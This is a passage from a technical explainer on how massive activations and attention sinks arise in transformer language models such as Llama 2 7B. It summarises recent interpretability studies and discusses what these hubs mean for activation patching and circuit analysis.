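The massive channels also share nearly the same eigenvector $s$. When a token aligns with it, they all become extreme together, and the ratio between any two is fixed at $\lambda_a/\lambda_b$. This ratio matters later, when RMSNorm removes the overall scale.

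### Single large weights

A single neuron can make one eigenvalue dominate. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in nearly the same direction and $D_{ki}$ is unusually large, the neuron's term $D_{ki}\,g_iu_i^{\top}$ is approximately a multiple of $ss^{\top}$ and outweighs everything else in $U_k$. The abnormally large entries of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ that Sun and colleagues found fit this pattern, because they belong to neurons whose gate and up rows are almost parallel.

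In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identify such a neuron in Llama 2 7B, neuron 7890 in the MLP of layer 2. Its gate and up vectors are exceptionally long. The first token opens its gate and produces a huge activation, while later tokens barely activate it. Most of its output weights are near zero, but a few are large, including the weight to channel 2533, one of the model's two massive channels. Using a different method, Mao and colleagues also identify neuron 7890, along with neuron 10411.

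Sun and colleagues connect these findings to earlier work on "super weights", whose alignment can produce massive activations, and "massive weights", whose perturbation makes a model's performance collapse.

### From extreme values to an attention sink

The two largest first-token values in Llama 2 7B, 2,622 and 1,547, give the vector a length of about 3,044. RMSNorm multiplies every channel by 64/3,044, where 64 is the square root of the number of channels, 4,096. The two massive values become 55.1 and 32.5, while a channel with the median magnitude of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Because the ratio between the massive values is fixed, the result is a sparse vector that barely depends on the text. Sun and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the vectors of tokens that have massive activations. These vectors differ before the step-up block, but afterwards their cosine similarities are close to 1.

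Trained models also multiply each normalised channel by a learned scale, which the formula leaves out. The scaling makes the outliers much smaller but doesn't remove the imbalance. At the attention block right after the injection, Li and colleagues measured 1.26 in channel 2533 and an average magnitude of 0.005 in the other channels, a ratio of 263.

A sparse input gives a simple key. If $\mathcal C$ is the set of massive channels, $\tilde x_c$ the normalised value in channel $c$, and $w_c$ the row of the head's key matrix that reads it, then

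$$k_{\mathrm{sink}}\approx\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\tilde x_c\,w_c.$$

In practice these keys span only one or two dimensions, although a head in Llama 2 7B has 128. A head can therefore learn queries that match one known vector, without responding to anything in the text. Suppose its queries score the first token 5 points higher than each of 99 other tokens. Since $e^5\approx148$, the softmax gives the first token 148/(148 + 99), or 60%, of the attention. A lead of 7 points gives it 92%.

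The first token has a nearly constant key in other heads too, but not all of them have sinks. Sun and colleagues compared a head that has a sink with one that does not. In the head with the sink, the queries lie closer to the constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, while in the other head they are about equally far from both. Li and colleagues found a similar division in the weights. When the main direction of a head's query matrix is aligned with the sink key, the head gives the first token a positive score for nearly every query. This resembles the effect of channel 447 in GPT-2.

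### How the first token triggers the MLP

The MLP applies the same weights at every position, so something earlier must make the first token different. Llama models do not add position information to the embeddings, so the difference must come from attention. Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, while every later token receives a mixture of information from itself and earlier tokens.

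Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item of seven models in the first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values. Items rarely developed massive activations at later positions.

Li and colleagues tested the explanation by stopping the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, leaving the rest of the attention pattern unchanged. In both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, that token became a new sink. A token evidently does not need to be first to become a sink, provided that its attention output contains only the token itself.

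Why an unmixed output stands out is less clear. Peng and colleagues model the value vectors as having unit length and a cosine of $\alpha$ with a common direction. If a token attends to position $s$ with weight $p_s$, the expected squared length of its attention output $o$ is

$$\mathbb E\lVert o\rVert^2=\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\sum_s p_s^2.$$

For the first token, the only weight is 1, so the result is 1. With $\alpha^2=0.3$ and even attention over ten tokens, it falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The decline is gentler in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token, the average length is 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth.

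A 6% difference in vector length between the first two positions seems too small to be a reliable signal. In a control experiment by Li and colleagues, multiplying a token's attention output by a constant did not turn the token into a sink, but amplifying the output's deviation from the average value vector did. The MLP therefore probably responds to a direction that mixing value vectors would weaken, not to the vector's length.

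Peng and colleagues describe the result as a two-layer circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, once they subtract the output of one confounding head, the vectors of first tokens form their own cluster inside the first layer's MLP. The second layer's MLP then turns this cluster into a long vector with a fixed direction, which was nearly identical across 1,024 texts. The evidence for the cluster comes from two-dimensional plots, so it is weaker than the evidence from the masking experiment.

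Periods and newlines reach the same state in a different way. Sun and colleagues report that the embeddings of these tokens are nearly parallel to the learned scales of RMSNorm, so normalisation leaves them unusually large. As a result, in several early heads the delimiter attends mostly to itself, whatever precedes it, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

Some models recognise the BOS token's embedding instead of the position. Peng and colleagues compared sink rates with and without the token:

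| Model | Layers counted | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | all | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | all but the first two | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | all | 87.5% | 1.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | all but the first two | 87.9% | 1.9% |

Llama has both mechanisms. Its BOS embedding produces sinks in the first two layers, and from the third layer on, the position circuit works equally well without that embedding. Mistral has only the embedding mechanism, which Peng and colleagues attribute to training with sliding-window attention, where the first token soon falls outside the window. The models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed BOS token similarly depended on that token.

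The position circuit also takes time to learn. Peng and colleagues trained a model of about 1 billion parameters without a BOS token. Its sink rate was 10% after 20 billion tokens and reached 80% in their run of 100 billion tokens.

### Repeated tokens

Any other token whose attention output is unmixed will also trigger the MLP, and repetition produces such tokens. Suppose a text begins with several copies of one token. Without position information in the embeddings, all the copies have the same value vector $v$, and the output for copy $t$ is

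$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{ts}\,v=v,$$

because the attention weights sum to one. The attention pattern makes no difference. Each copy gets exactly the output that the first token gets, the MLP gives each one the same massive activation, and the next layer starts again from identical vectors. This is why Gu and colleagues measured sink rates of zero for Llama and Mistral on repeated tokens.

The argument is exact only for copies at the beginning of a text, because a run of repeated tokens later on also attends to whatever came before it. Li and colleagues suggest that such runs can still trigger the same MLP neurons, since averaging identical vectors does not reduce their variance the way averaging different ones does. This is their interpretation of earlier work on repeated tokens, not their own experimental result.

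Extra copies of the first token make predictions worse. Peng and colleagues measured the loss on the rest of the text in Llama 3.2 1B. Starting with eight BOS tokens instead of one raised the loss from 3.22 to 3.92. Without BOS tokens, repeating the first ordinary token eight times raised the loss from 3.32 to 3.66. An analyst who pads prompts to equal length with BOS tokens and does not mask the padding will therefore create several hubs and make the model's predictions less accurate.

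### Rival accounts

Several other studies offer explanations of massive activations or sinks that concentrate on different links of the chain. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, study the gradients that flow backwards through the model to find out why training creates the chain at all.

| Account | Proposed cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic amplifier | One input direction shared by all massive channels | Analysis of MLP weights in Llama models | Massive channels have by far the largest $U_k$, and only in step-up and step-down blocks |
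| Gating channel | One channel of the MLP's input | Random inputs to an MLP of Llama 3.2 1B, with the largest value moved to a chosen channel | Massive output for channel 894, but not for channels 0 or 1742 |
| Single layer | One layer's MLP and the RMSNorm before it | Removal of each from Qwen3-4B | Without the MLP, extreme values appear but fade; without the RMSNorm, they last but are smaller |
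| Gradient sink | Gradients that attention sinks send to the first token | Training with these gradients weakened | Sinks remain and massive activations shrink |
| GPT-2 circuit | Channel 447 at the first position | Small change to the channel after normalisation | Nearly all heads from layer 4 on change their attention to the first token |

Mao and colleagues challenge the assumption behind the quadratic form, which is that SiLU acts as the identity. For the first token in six models, they compared SiLU's inputs with its outputs across all neurons of the step-up MLP. If SiLU acted as the identity, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. Llama 2 7B came closest, with 0.97 and 0.81, and they judge it the only model that approximately satisfies the assumption. The figures for Qwen2.5 1.5B were 0.23 and 0.16.

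Their alternative does not need the assumption. If input channel $c$ takes a large positive value $z$ while the others stay fixed, the MLP's output approaches

$$y\approx z^2\sum_{i:\,g_{ic}>0}g_{ic}\,u_{ic}\,D_{:,i},$$

where $D_{:,i}$ is the column of output weights for neuron $i$. (If the channel's value is large and negative, as in the Qwen models, the sum runs over neurons with negative $g_{ic}$.) The output still grows with the square of the input. What changes is that neurons with closed gates drop out of the sum. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first token has a value of about 8.8 in channel 894, while its other channels stay below 2 in magnitude. Neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum's squared coefficients, and the large entries in its output column are in the massive channels. The two accounts therefore disagree less than they seem to. SiLU can distort most neurons severely and still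 act as the identity on the few that produce the massive activation.

Mao and colleagues also conclude that channel 894 controls whether massive activations appear. The channel is a powerful trigger, but their test on real sentences does not show that it is necessary. They overwrote the channel at the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero. It fell to 0.46, and the massive activations disappeared, only when the value was −7.5 or lower. In their example of ordinary tokens, the channel ranged from −0.8 to 1.0, so giving the first token a normal value would not have removed its sink. Most likely, the token's other channels also help to open the gate of neuron 1417, and only a strongly negative value in channel 894 outweighs them.

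The single-layer account has a similar weakness, because other blocks can evidently produce massive activations too, at least temporarily. Shi and colleagues state that massive activations emerge in only one layer, but when they removed that layer's MLP from Qwen3-4B, extreme values still arose in the middle layers before fading. Sun and colleagues found two step-up blocks in Qwen2.5 7B, which also suggests that more than one block sometimes contributes.

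Chen and colleagues start from a puzzle. RMSNorm removes the length of a vector before every block, so a model seems to gain little from values in the thousands. Their answer is that a long vector protects the first token during training. If $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $g_t$ is now the gradient arriving at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient that reaches the value vector of token $s$ is

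$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}A_{ts}\,g_t.$$

The attention weights that carry information forwards also carry gradients backwards. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the weights a token receives add up to 1 on average. A sink that takes half of every token's attention receives a total of 1,024, and any component the gradients share accumulates there. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink. In the models they examined, the median gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. A gradient passing back through RMSNorm shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the input vector, so a massive activation reduces the excess gradient before it reaches earlier layers.

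To test this, they trained models in which each value vector $v$ is multiplied by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2+C)$, where $C$ is a positive scale learned for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so the factor weakens their gradients most. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient went from about 40 times that of its neighbours to 5.6 times. The sinks remained but the massive activations shrank considerably, and the same happened at 1 billion parameters. Because the factor also changes the forward pass, they trained a control model in which only the gradients changed. It also kept its sinks while its massive activations shrank, which is good evidence that gradients influence how large the activations become.

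This account reverses the order of cause and effect, but both orders can be true because they apply on different timescales. Sinks create gradients that encourage massive activations during training, and massive activations then help to create sinks each time the finished model processes a text.

The gradient account is incomplete, however. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that it explains why activations should reach a certain size but includes no penalty for exceeding it, so it cannot predict that they will peak and then decline during training. The paper's results instead support the view that the optimizer causes outliers in fixed channels. Consistent with the objection, Sun and colleagues found that the largest activation was 3,818 after a training run of 100 billion tokens but only 1,848 after a separate run of 200 billion, although sinks were more common after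 the longer run. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that adding gates to the attention output in Pythia-410M reduces sinks, value gradients and massive activations together. This result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' work but less specific, because it doesn't show which reduction caused which.

### Massive activations without sinks, and sinks without massive activations

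Shi and colleagues describe sinks as a consequence of massive activations. If this is always true, a model without massive activations should have no sinks. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the recipe at a time. Their sink ratio is similar to Gu and colleagues' sink rate, but the sink can be at any position in the first half of the text.

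| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second RMSNorm at the output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention blocks instead of MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
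| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

A second RMSNorm, which limits how much any block can add to the residual stream, reduced the largest activation by a factor of seven but left the sink ratio almost unchanged. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so one extreme channel cannot shrink the others. The model trained with it had almost no massive activations but more sinks than the baseline. It still used the first token as its sink, but by some other mechanism, as does the GPT-2 variant with a learned vector at the first position.

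In the last two rows, the opposite happened, and the largest activation grew while sinks became rarer. It tripled without weight decay. Restricting the loss to late positions made it ten times larger and reduced the sink ratio to 13%. That ratio was measured on texts of 64 tokens, while the training loss covered no position before 1,024, so the measurement would miss sinks that form only in long texts. If the ratio is similar in long texts, it also fits poorly with the gradient account, under which we would expect smaller activations where there are fewer sinks.

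Massive activations still appeared in the model without MLPs, but they were about a sixth of the baseline size and built up gradually over many layers. A gated MLP is therefore an efficient way to produce them but not the only one.

These experiments concern what a model can learn under a different training recipe, so they do not rule out a role for massive activations in the sinks of existing models. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the first token's massive activation roughly halved the attention that token received in the next layer, to 0.46. This is still far more than an even share in a text of more than a few tokens, so even in this model the massive activation seems to be only part of the cause.

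### A compact circuit behind a hub

A hub can arise from a few components even if it affects too many others to fit the sparsity assumption. In Llama 2 7B, the main path to the first token's massive activations consists of attention outputs at that token's position, which carry no information from other tokens, two neurons in the layer 2 MLP, and two residual stream channels. Dozens of later blocks and hundreds of heads then read these activations.

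This gives the analyst a practical place to intervene. Editing the output of one MLP at one position changes the massive activation for all later layers, whereas editing the channels afterwards means choosing a layer and leaving the earlier ones unchanged. It also helps the analyst interpret results. If a circuit for some task includes neuron 7890 at the first position, the neuron is probably there because it creates the hub on every text, not because it has anything to do with the task.

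The path is short but nonlinear. Where $y=\lambda(s\cdot x)^2$ holds, replacing an aligned input with an unaligned one reduces the output by $\lambda(s\cdot x)^2$, but a gradient estimate predicts twice that reduction. RMSNorm then adds an error in the other direction, because halving all the massive values together barely changes what later blocks receive. Tests of this circuit should therefore run the actual interventions rather than rely on gradient estimates.

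Other components can also stand in for parts of the circuit. Extreme values arose in Qwen3-4B without the usual MLP, and the sink in Llama 3.2 1B survived when the gating channel was set to zero. The evidence for the full chain comes from testing separate links in different models, so an analyst should check each link in the model being studied. The analyst can find candidate neurons from the large entries of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ in the step-up block. Setting these neurons at the first position to their values at ordinary tokens then tests whether the massive activations disappear and how much the attention sink weakens as a result.

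## Deciding whether an attention sink carries information

A sink appears as one bright column on a map of a head's attention weights. The column shows where the head attends, but not what it adds to the residual stream, which depends on the sink's value vector. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as concentrated attention on uninformative tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same pattern can also come from a head that sends a substantial update to every token.

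### No-op and broadcast sinks

If token $s$ is the sink, a head's output at position $t$ is

$$o_t=A_{ts}v_s+\sum_{j\neq s}A_{tj}v_j.$$

A no-op sink has a value vector near zero, so a head that attends almost entirely to it leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds roughly the same vector at every position that attends to it.

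As an example, two heads, A and B, process the same five-token text. In both heads, tokens 2 to 5 each give 90% of their attention to the first token and 10% to themselves, and their value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first token's value vector is (0, 0) in head A but (1, 0) in head B.

| Token | Update from head A | Update from head B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.1, 0) | (1.0, 0) |
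| 3 | (0, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 4 | (−0.1, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| 5 | (0, −0.1) | (0.9, −0.1) |

The attention maps are identical, but head B's updates are about nine times as long. Fesser and colleagues use two measurements to tell such heads apart. One is the length of the sink's value divided by the average length of the other tokens' values, which is 0 for head A and 1 for head B. The other is the stable rank of the matrix $U$ whose rows are the updates:

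$$\mathrm{sr}(U)=\frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest of the singular values $\sigma_i$. The stable rank is 1 if every update is a multiple of one vector. It is 0.04/0.02 = 2 for head A and 3.28/3.26, or about 1.01, for head B. It ignores the size of the updates, so a broadcast sink needs both a stable rank near 1 and a value of ordinary length.

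A small output guarantees a small sink value only if the attention is very concentrated. Suppose every relevant query gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, no output is longer than $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$. Fesser and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and $V_{\max}=1$, the limit is 0.17 for $\epsilon=0.1$. For $\epsilon=0.5$ it is 1.1, which rules out nothing, because the other half of the attention could cancel the sink's contribution. Conversely, a head that gives half its attention to a sink with a value of exactly zero can still add an update half as long as an ordinary value. When attention is only moderately concentrated on the sink, the analyst should measure the head's output directly.

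### Swapping the sink's value

Fesser and colleagues checked these measurements on two synthetic tasks. In the no-op task, a single head receives 32 tokens, each a random vector, and has to leave some unchanged and erase the others. The tokens to be left unchanged put 99.3% of their attention on a dedicated sink token, while the tokens to be erased put 1.2% on it. After the output projection, the sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

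In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find the token with the largest component along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of that token to every token. One trained model did this mainly in its first layer. In that layer, the chosen token's value vector was about as long as the others, and the update had a stable rank of about 1. In a second model, both layers gave over 90% of their attention to the chosen token. The broadcast-task interventions used this second model, and the table gives the mean squared error after each one.

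| Intervention | No-op task | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another input | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| Remove attention to the sink | 0.14 | 2.27 |

The two swaps had different effects in the broadcast task, although they look equally harmful. Swapping in the other input's sink value made the model produce nearly the output that the other input's chosen token would require, and the error against that target fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Swapping in an ordinary value raised that error to 2.12. The sink's value in layer 2 therefore carried the specific content of the broadcast. Zeroing the sink's value in layer 1 did even more damage (an error of 4.37), but swapping it transferred almost nothing, so a sink can be essential to a computation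 without carrying the content the analyst is looking for.

Both kinds of sink occur in DINOv2 Giant, a pretrained vision transformer. One kind, found mostly in the early and middle layers, has value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. The other, found mostly in deeper layers, has value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank near 1. Zeroing the value vectors changed the model's final representations very little for the first kind but substantially for the second.

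The same experiments showed that a broadcast need not carry information about the input. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast sink's value with its average, or with its value on another image, the change was much smaller than when they used an ordinary token's value. Most of the broadcast was evidently the same for every image. If head B's sink always has the value (1, 0), the head mostly adds a bias. The analyst has to swap the value between inputs to detect this, because neither value length nor stable rank on a single input can reveal it.

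Counts of each kind depend on how strictly one defines a sink. In another vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found 0.25 no-op sinks per image when 90% of queries had to give the sink at least half their attention, but only 0.02 when every query had to. The stricter rule excludes any head that is active for even a few tokens, and those heads may be the most interesting.

### What the first token can broadcast in a language model

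In a vision transformer, every position can attend to every other, so a sink can collect information from the whole image before passing it on. In a causal language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector in each head and layer depends only on that token. If every prompt begins with the same BOS token, these vectors are the same on every prompt, and a broadcast from the BOS token cannot carry information about the text.

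The amount of the sink's value vector that each position receives can still vary. A head that gives the BOS token 90% of its attention at one position and 20% at another adds different amounts of the same vector, and later layers could use the difference. Sinks at later positions, such as the first period in Llama 2 7B, can also attend to earlier text, so their values might carry information from it. Massive activations make these tokens' normalised vectors nearly constant, so the values can carry little of this information, but only a swap between prompts can show whether they carry any.

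### Limiting how far information spreads

A sink without information may still be useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models risk over-mixing: each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations may become too similar. Attention to a sink reduces the blending. They bound how strongly a change in token $i$'s initial vector can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

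$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change, and $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight for the path's step at layer $\ell$, summed over heads, with an extra term when the path stays at the same token. If a model has one head per layer and 80% of every token's attention goes to the sink, the attention weights on a path that moves between ordinary tokens three times multiply to at most 0.2³, or 0.8%. More layers and longer texts create more paths, so by this argument larger models and models trained on longer contexts should have more sinks.

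A constant broadcast would help in the same way. Fesser and colleagues prove that adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Google's Gemma 7B by changing one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much each token's representation changed at every layer. The effect spread much more when they removed the BOS token. This fits the argument, but removing the token may also have damaged the model in other ways, as it did in their own small model trained with a fixed BOS token.

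Their training experiments avoid that problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, with contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became much more common as the context grew. The higher sink rates of the larger Llama 3.1 models also match the prediction, though many other things change with model size.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* likewise concludes that sinks suppress mixing among the other tokens. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the conference version of the work by Sun and colleagues, proposes that sinks bias individual heads toward short-range dependencies. These two functions are compatible, because a head that reads only a few nearby tokens also mixes less.

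### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a stronger claim about one task. Each input has a BOS token, one trigger token at a random position, and other tokens with random content. The attention layer must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. If a single softmax layer's worst-case error on this task is small enough, then with high probability it must give BOS nearly all the attention at every position except the trigger.

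The proof works by contradiction. Let $\eta$ be the largest error. The BOS token attends only to itself and must output zero, so its value vector has norm at most $\eta$, which makes it a no-op sink. Now suppose that some other position, where the output must also be zero, regularly gives a fixed share $\gamma$ of its attention to an ordinary token. Ran-Milo shows that the ordinary token's value vector then has norm at most roughly $\eta/\gamma$, which rules out cancellation between several large values.

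If this happens often enough, there are two ordinary tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in one content coordinate but both have value vectors near zero. Putting each between BOS and the trigger gives two three-token inputs whose correct outputs at the trigger differ by $(z-z')/2$. The model's outputs are both close to multiples of the trigger's own value vector. If the coordinate is chosen suitably, no two multiples of that vector differ by $(z-z')/2$, so the error cannot be small.

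The sink forms because softmax requires attention weights to sum to one. Replacing softmax with ReLU removes that requirement, and a single ReLU layer can solve the same task exactly with no attention to BOS. Among the models Ran-Milo trained on 16-token inputs, only the softmax versions formed sinks.

For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head gave BOS almost no attention. The theorem also concerns a single artificial task, so it doesn't show that language modelling requires sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) gives indirect evidence that sinks serve a purpose. It found that each component of GPT-2's sink circuit is missing from at least one other architecture that still has sinks.

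### Fewer sinks at the same loss

Barbero and colleagues' own results show that the sink rate can vary greatly without affecting the loss. The models in this table could attend within the current document, and those in the last two rows could also attend to a BOS token fixed at the start of the context. None could attend to anything else.

| BOS token in training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
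|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Before each document | BOS and text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Before each document | Text | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Fixed at the start of the context | BOS and text | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Fixed at the start of the context | Text | 0.0% | 7.78 |

The first model predicts as well as the fourth with less than a third as many sink heads. The model that Sun and colleagues trained with a loss only on late positions also had far fewer sinks than their baseline at the same perplexity. Removing a sink from a finished model that relies on it has a very different effect, as the last row shows.

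None of this contradicts the theorem. More than a quarter of the heads in the first model still have sinks, and the theorem requires a sink only where a softmax head has to switch off precisely. Language-modelling loss is an average, so it may hardly change if some heads add small unwanted updates. A model can also switch heads off in other ways, such as gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a learned factor. Su and colleagues report that gating reduces sinks and improves performance. Gates can also limit mixing, because a head whose output is near zero mixes in almost nothing, wherever it attends.

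Ran-Milo expects that penalising attention to BOS would lead a model with softmax attention and no gates to build an equivalent sink at another position, head or layer. A low sink rate for the first token is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks no-op sinks.

### Heads that switch between dormant and active

The trigger task resembles the behaviour of some real heads. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. In their example, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

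Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call such heads active or dormant depending on how much they contribute for a given token. They reproduced the behaviour in a one-layer model trained on sequences of characters. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger. After any other character, the next is drawn with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current character. The MLP learned these probabilities, and the attention head learned the copying. At the 61 non-trigger characters, the head attended to the start token, whose value vector had become small. Guo and colleagues attribute this to mutual reinforcement during training, in which more attention to the start token favours a smaller value vector there, which in turn favours more attention.

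One head in Llama 2 7B is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text. Zeroing its output on Wikipedia text does not change the loss, so an analyst who tested the head only on that text would wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

A single neuron may be able to operate such a switch. As Guo and colleagues note, Gurnee and colleagues proposed "attention deactivation neurons" in 2024, which turn heads off by steering their attention to the first token. Suppose a neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream at position $t$. Ignoring normalisation, it changes the first token's score by

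$$\Delta=\frac{a\,(W_Qw)\cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}},$$

where $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix and $k_1$ the first token's key. Because $k_1$ is nearly constant, the neuron pushes the score in the same direction on every text. In the earlier example with 99 other tokens, raising the first token's lead from 5 to 7 points cuts their combined share of the attention from 40% to 8%, so with a no-op sink the head's output shrinks to about a fifth. Such a neuron can matter to a circuit even though it adds nothing to the content that the head moves.

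*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores for finding inactive heads on 14 models. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the researchers zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive on that input. For most models, the best score was the average length of a head's output vector divided by the average for its layer, which worked better than attention to the first token.

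| Model | Heads zeroed by first-token attention | Heads zeroed by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The figures are the largest shares of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The last column slightly overstates how well the alternatives perform, because it takes the best of 11 scores for each model. The threshold for output length also varied less across tasks than the threshold for first-token attention. To mark 15% of heads in one OLMo 2 model as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a first-token attention threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The output length thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435.

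Output length can also mislead, because a head that broadcasts a constant vector has a long output but may carry no information about the prompt. Averaging over a whole text can hide a head that is active at only one token, like the apostrophe head, so a circuit analyst should look at each position separately.

The larger difficulty is choosing the prompts. Suppose a head raises the correct answer's logit by 3 on 2% of prompts and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.06, small enough for an analyst to discard, and a random sample of 50 prompts has a 36% chance of containing none that activate it. The analyst should record the effect on each prompt and include inputs likely to trigger the head, such as code for a head that seems idle on prose. If the effect appears only on some prompts, the circuit diagram should state the condition that activates the head, because a single importance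 score would be wrong for nearly every prompt.

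## Patching and attribution patching when hubs are present

Activation patching compares two runs of a model, so a hub affects the results only if its activations differ between them, and often they don't. When both prompts start with the same BOS token, every activation at that token's position is the same in both runs, so patching there changes nothing. Attribution patching also estimates an effect of zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations, which is exactly zero.

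This protection covers every token before the first difference between the prompts. In one pair from Kramár and colleagues, the clean prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt has "Ashley" in place of the second "Michael". The two runs are identical through the comma, so patching any sink in that stretch has no effect.

A score of zero means that the hub doesn't explain why the two outputs differ, which is usually what the analyst wants to know. The model may still need the hub. Attribution patching can also still misjudge other components, because a change to a later token's query can move that token's attention onto or off the sink, and gradients estimate such changes badly.

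### Baselines that expose a hub

Zero ablation removes the protection because it changes the hub by its entire value. For a massive activation, this can break the model, even where replacing the value with its mean is harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns more generally that simple ablations can move activations outside the range the model normally produces.

Zeroing can also make gradient estimates less accurate. Zhang and Wang compared it with resampling, which takes the replacement value from another prompt. On one task per model, the median error of attribution patching was 13.2% with zeroing and 4.9% with resampling in GPT-2, and 19.2% and 17.0% in Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-410M, zeroing had the lower error, at 9.4% compared with 13.3% for resampling.

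Prompts of different lengths cause trouble if the code matches positions by index. Suppose the first period is at position 6 in one prompt and position 8 in the other. In Llama 2 7B, both periods can have massive activations. Patching position 6 then replaces a massive vector with an ordinary one, and patching position 8 does the reverse. The analyst learns little about the task from either result. Padding the shorter prompt at the front causes the same mismatch by shifting its BOS token. Prompts with equal numbers of tokens avoid the padding problem, but the analyst still has to check that the sinks line up.

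Without a start token, the first ordinary word can become the hub. Patching it still has no effect if both prompts begin with the same word. If they begin with different words, the massive activations at the first position will probably be similar but not identical, and the analyst should measure the effect of the difference. Giving a BOS token to only one of the prompts is worse, because it shifts every later token by one position. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the run without the token would also lose nearly all its attention sinks.

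A sink can also move when the content changes. In the broadcast task from Fesser and colleagues, the token to be broadcast received the most attention in 95% of examples in the first layer and 98% in the second, so two random inputs usually have their sinks at different positions. Patching by index would therefore mostly replace a sink's activation with an ordinary token's.

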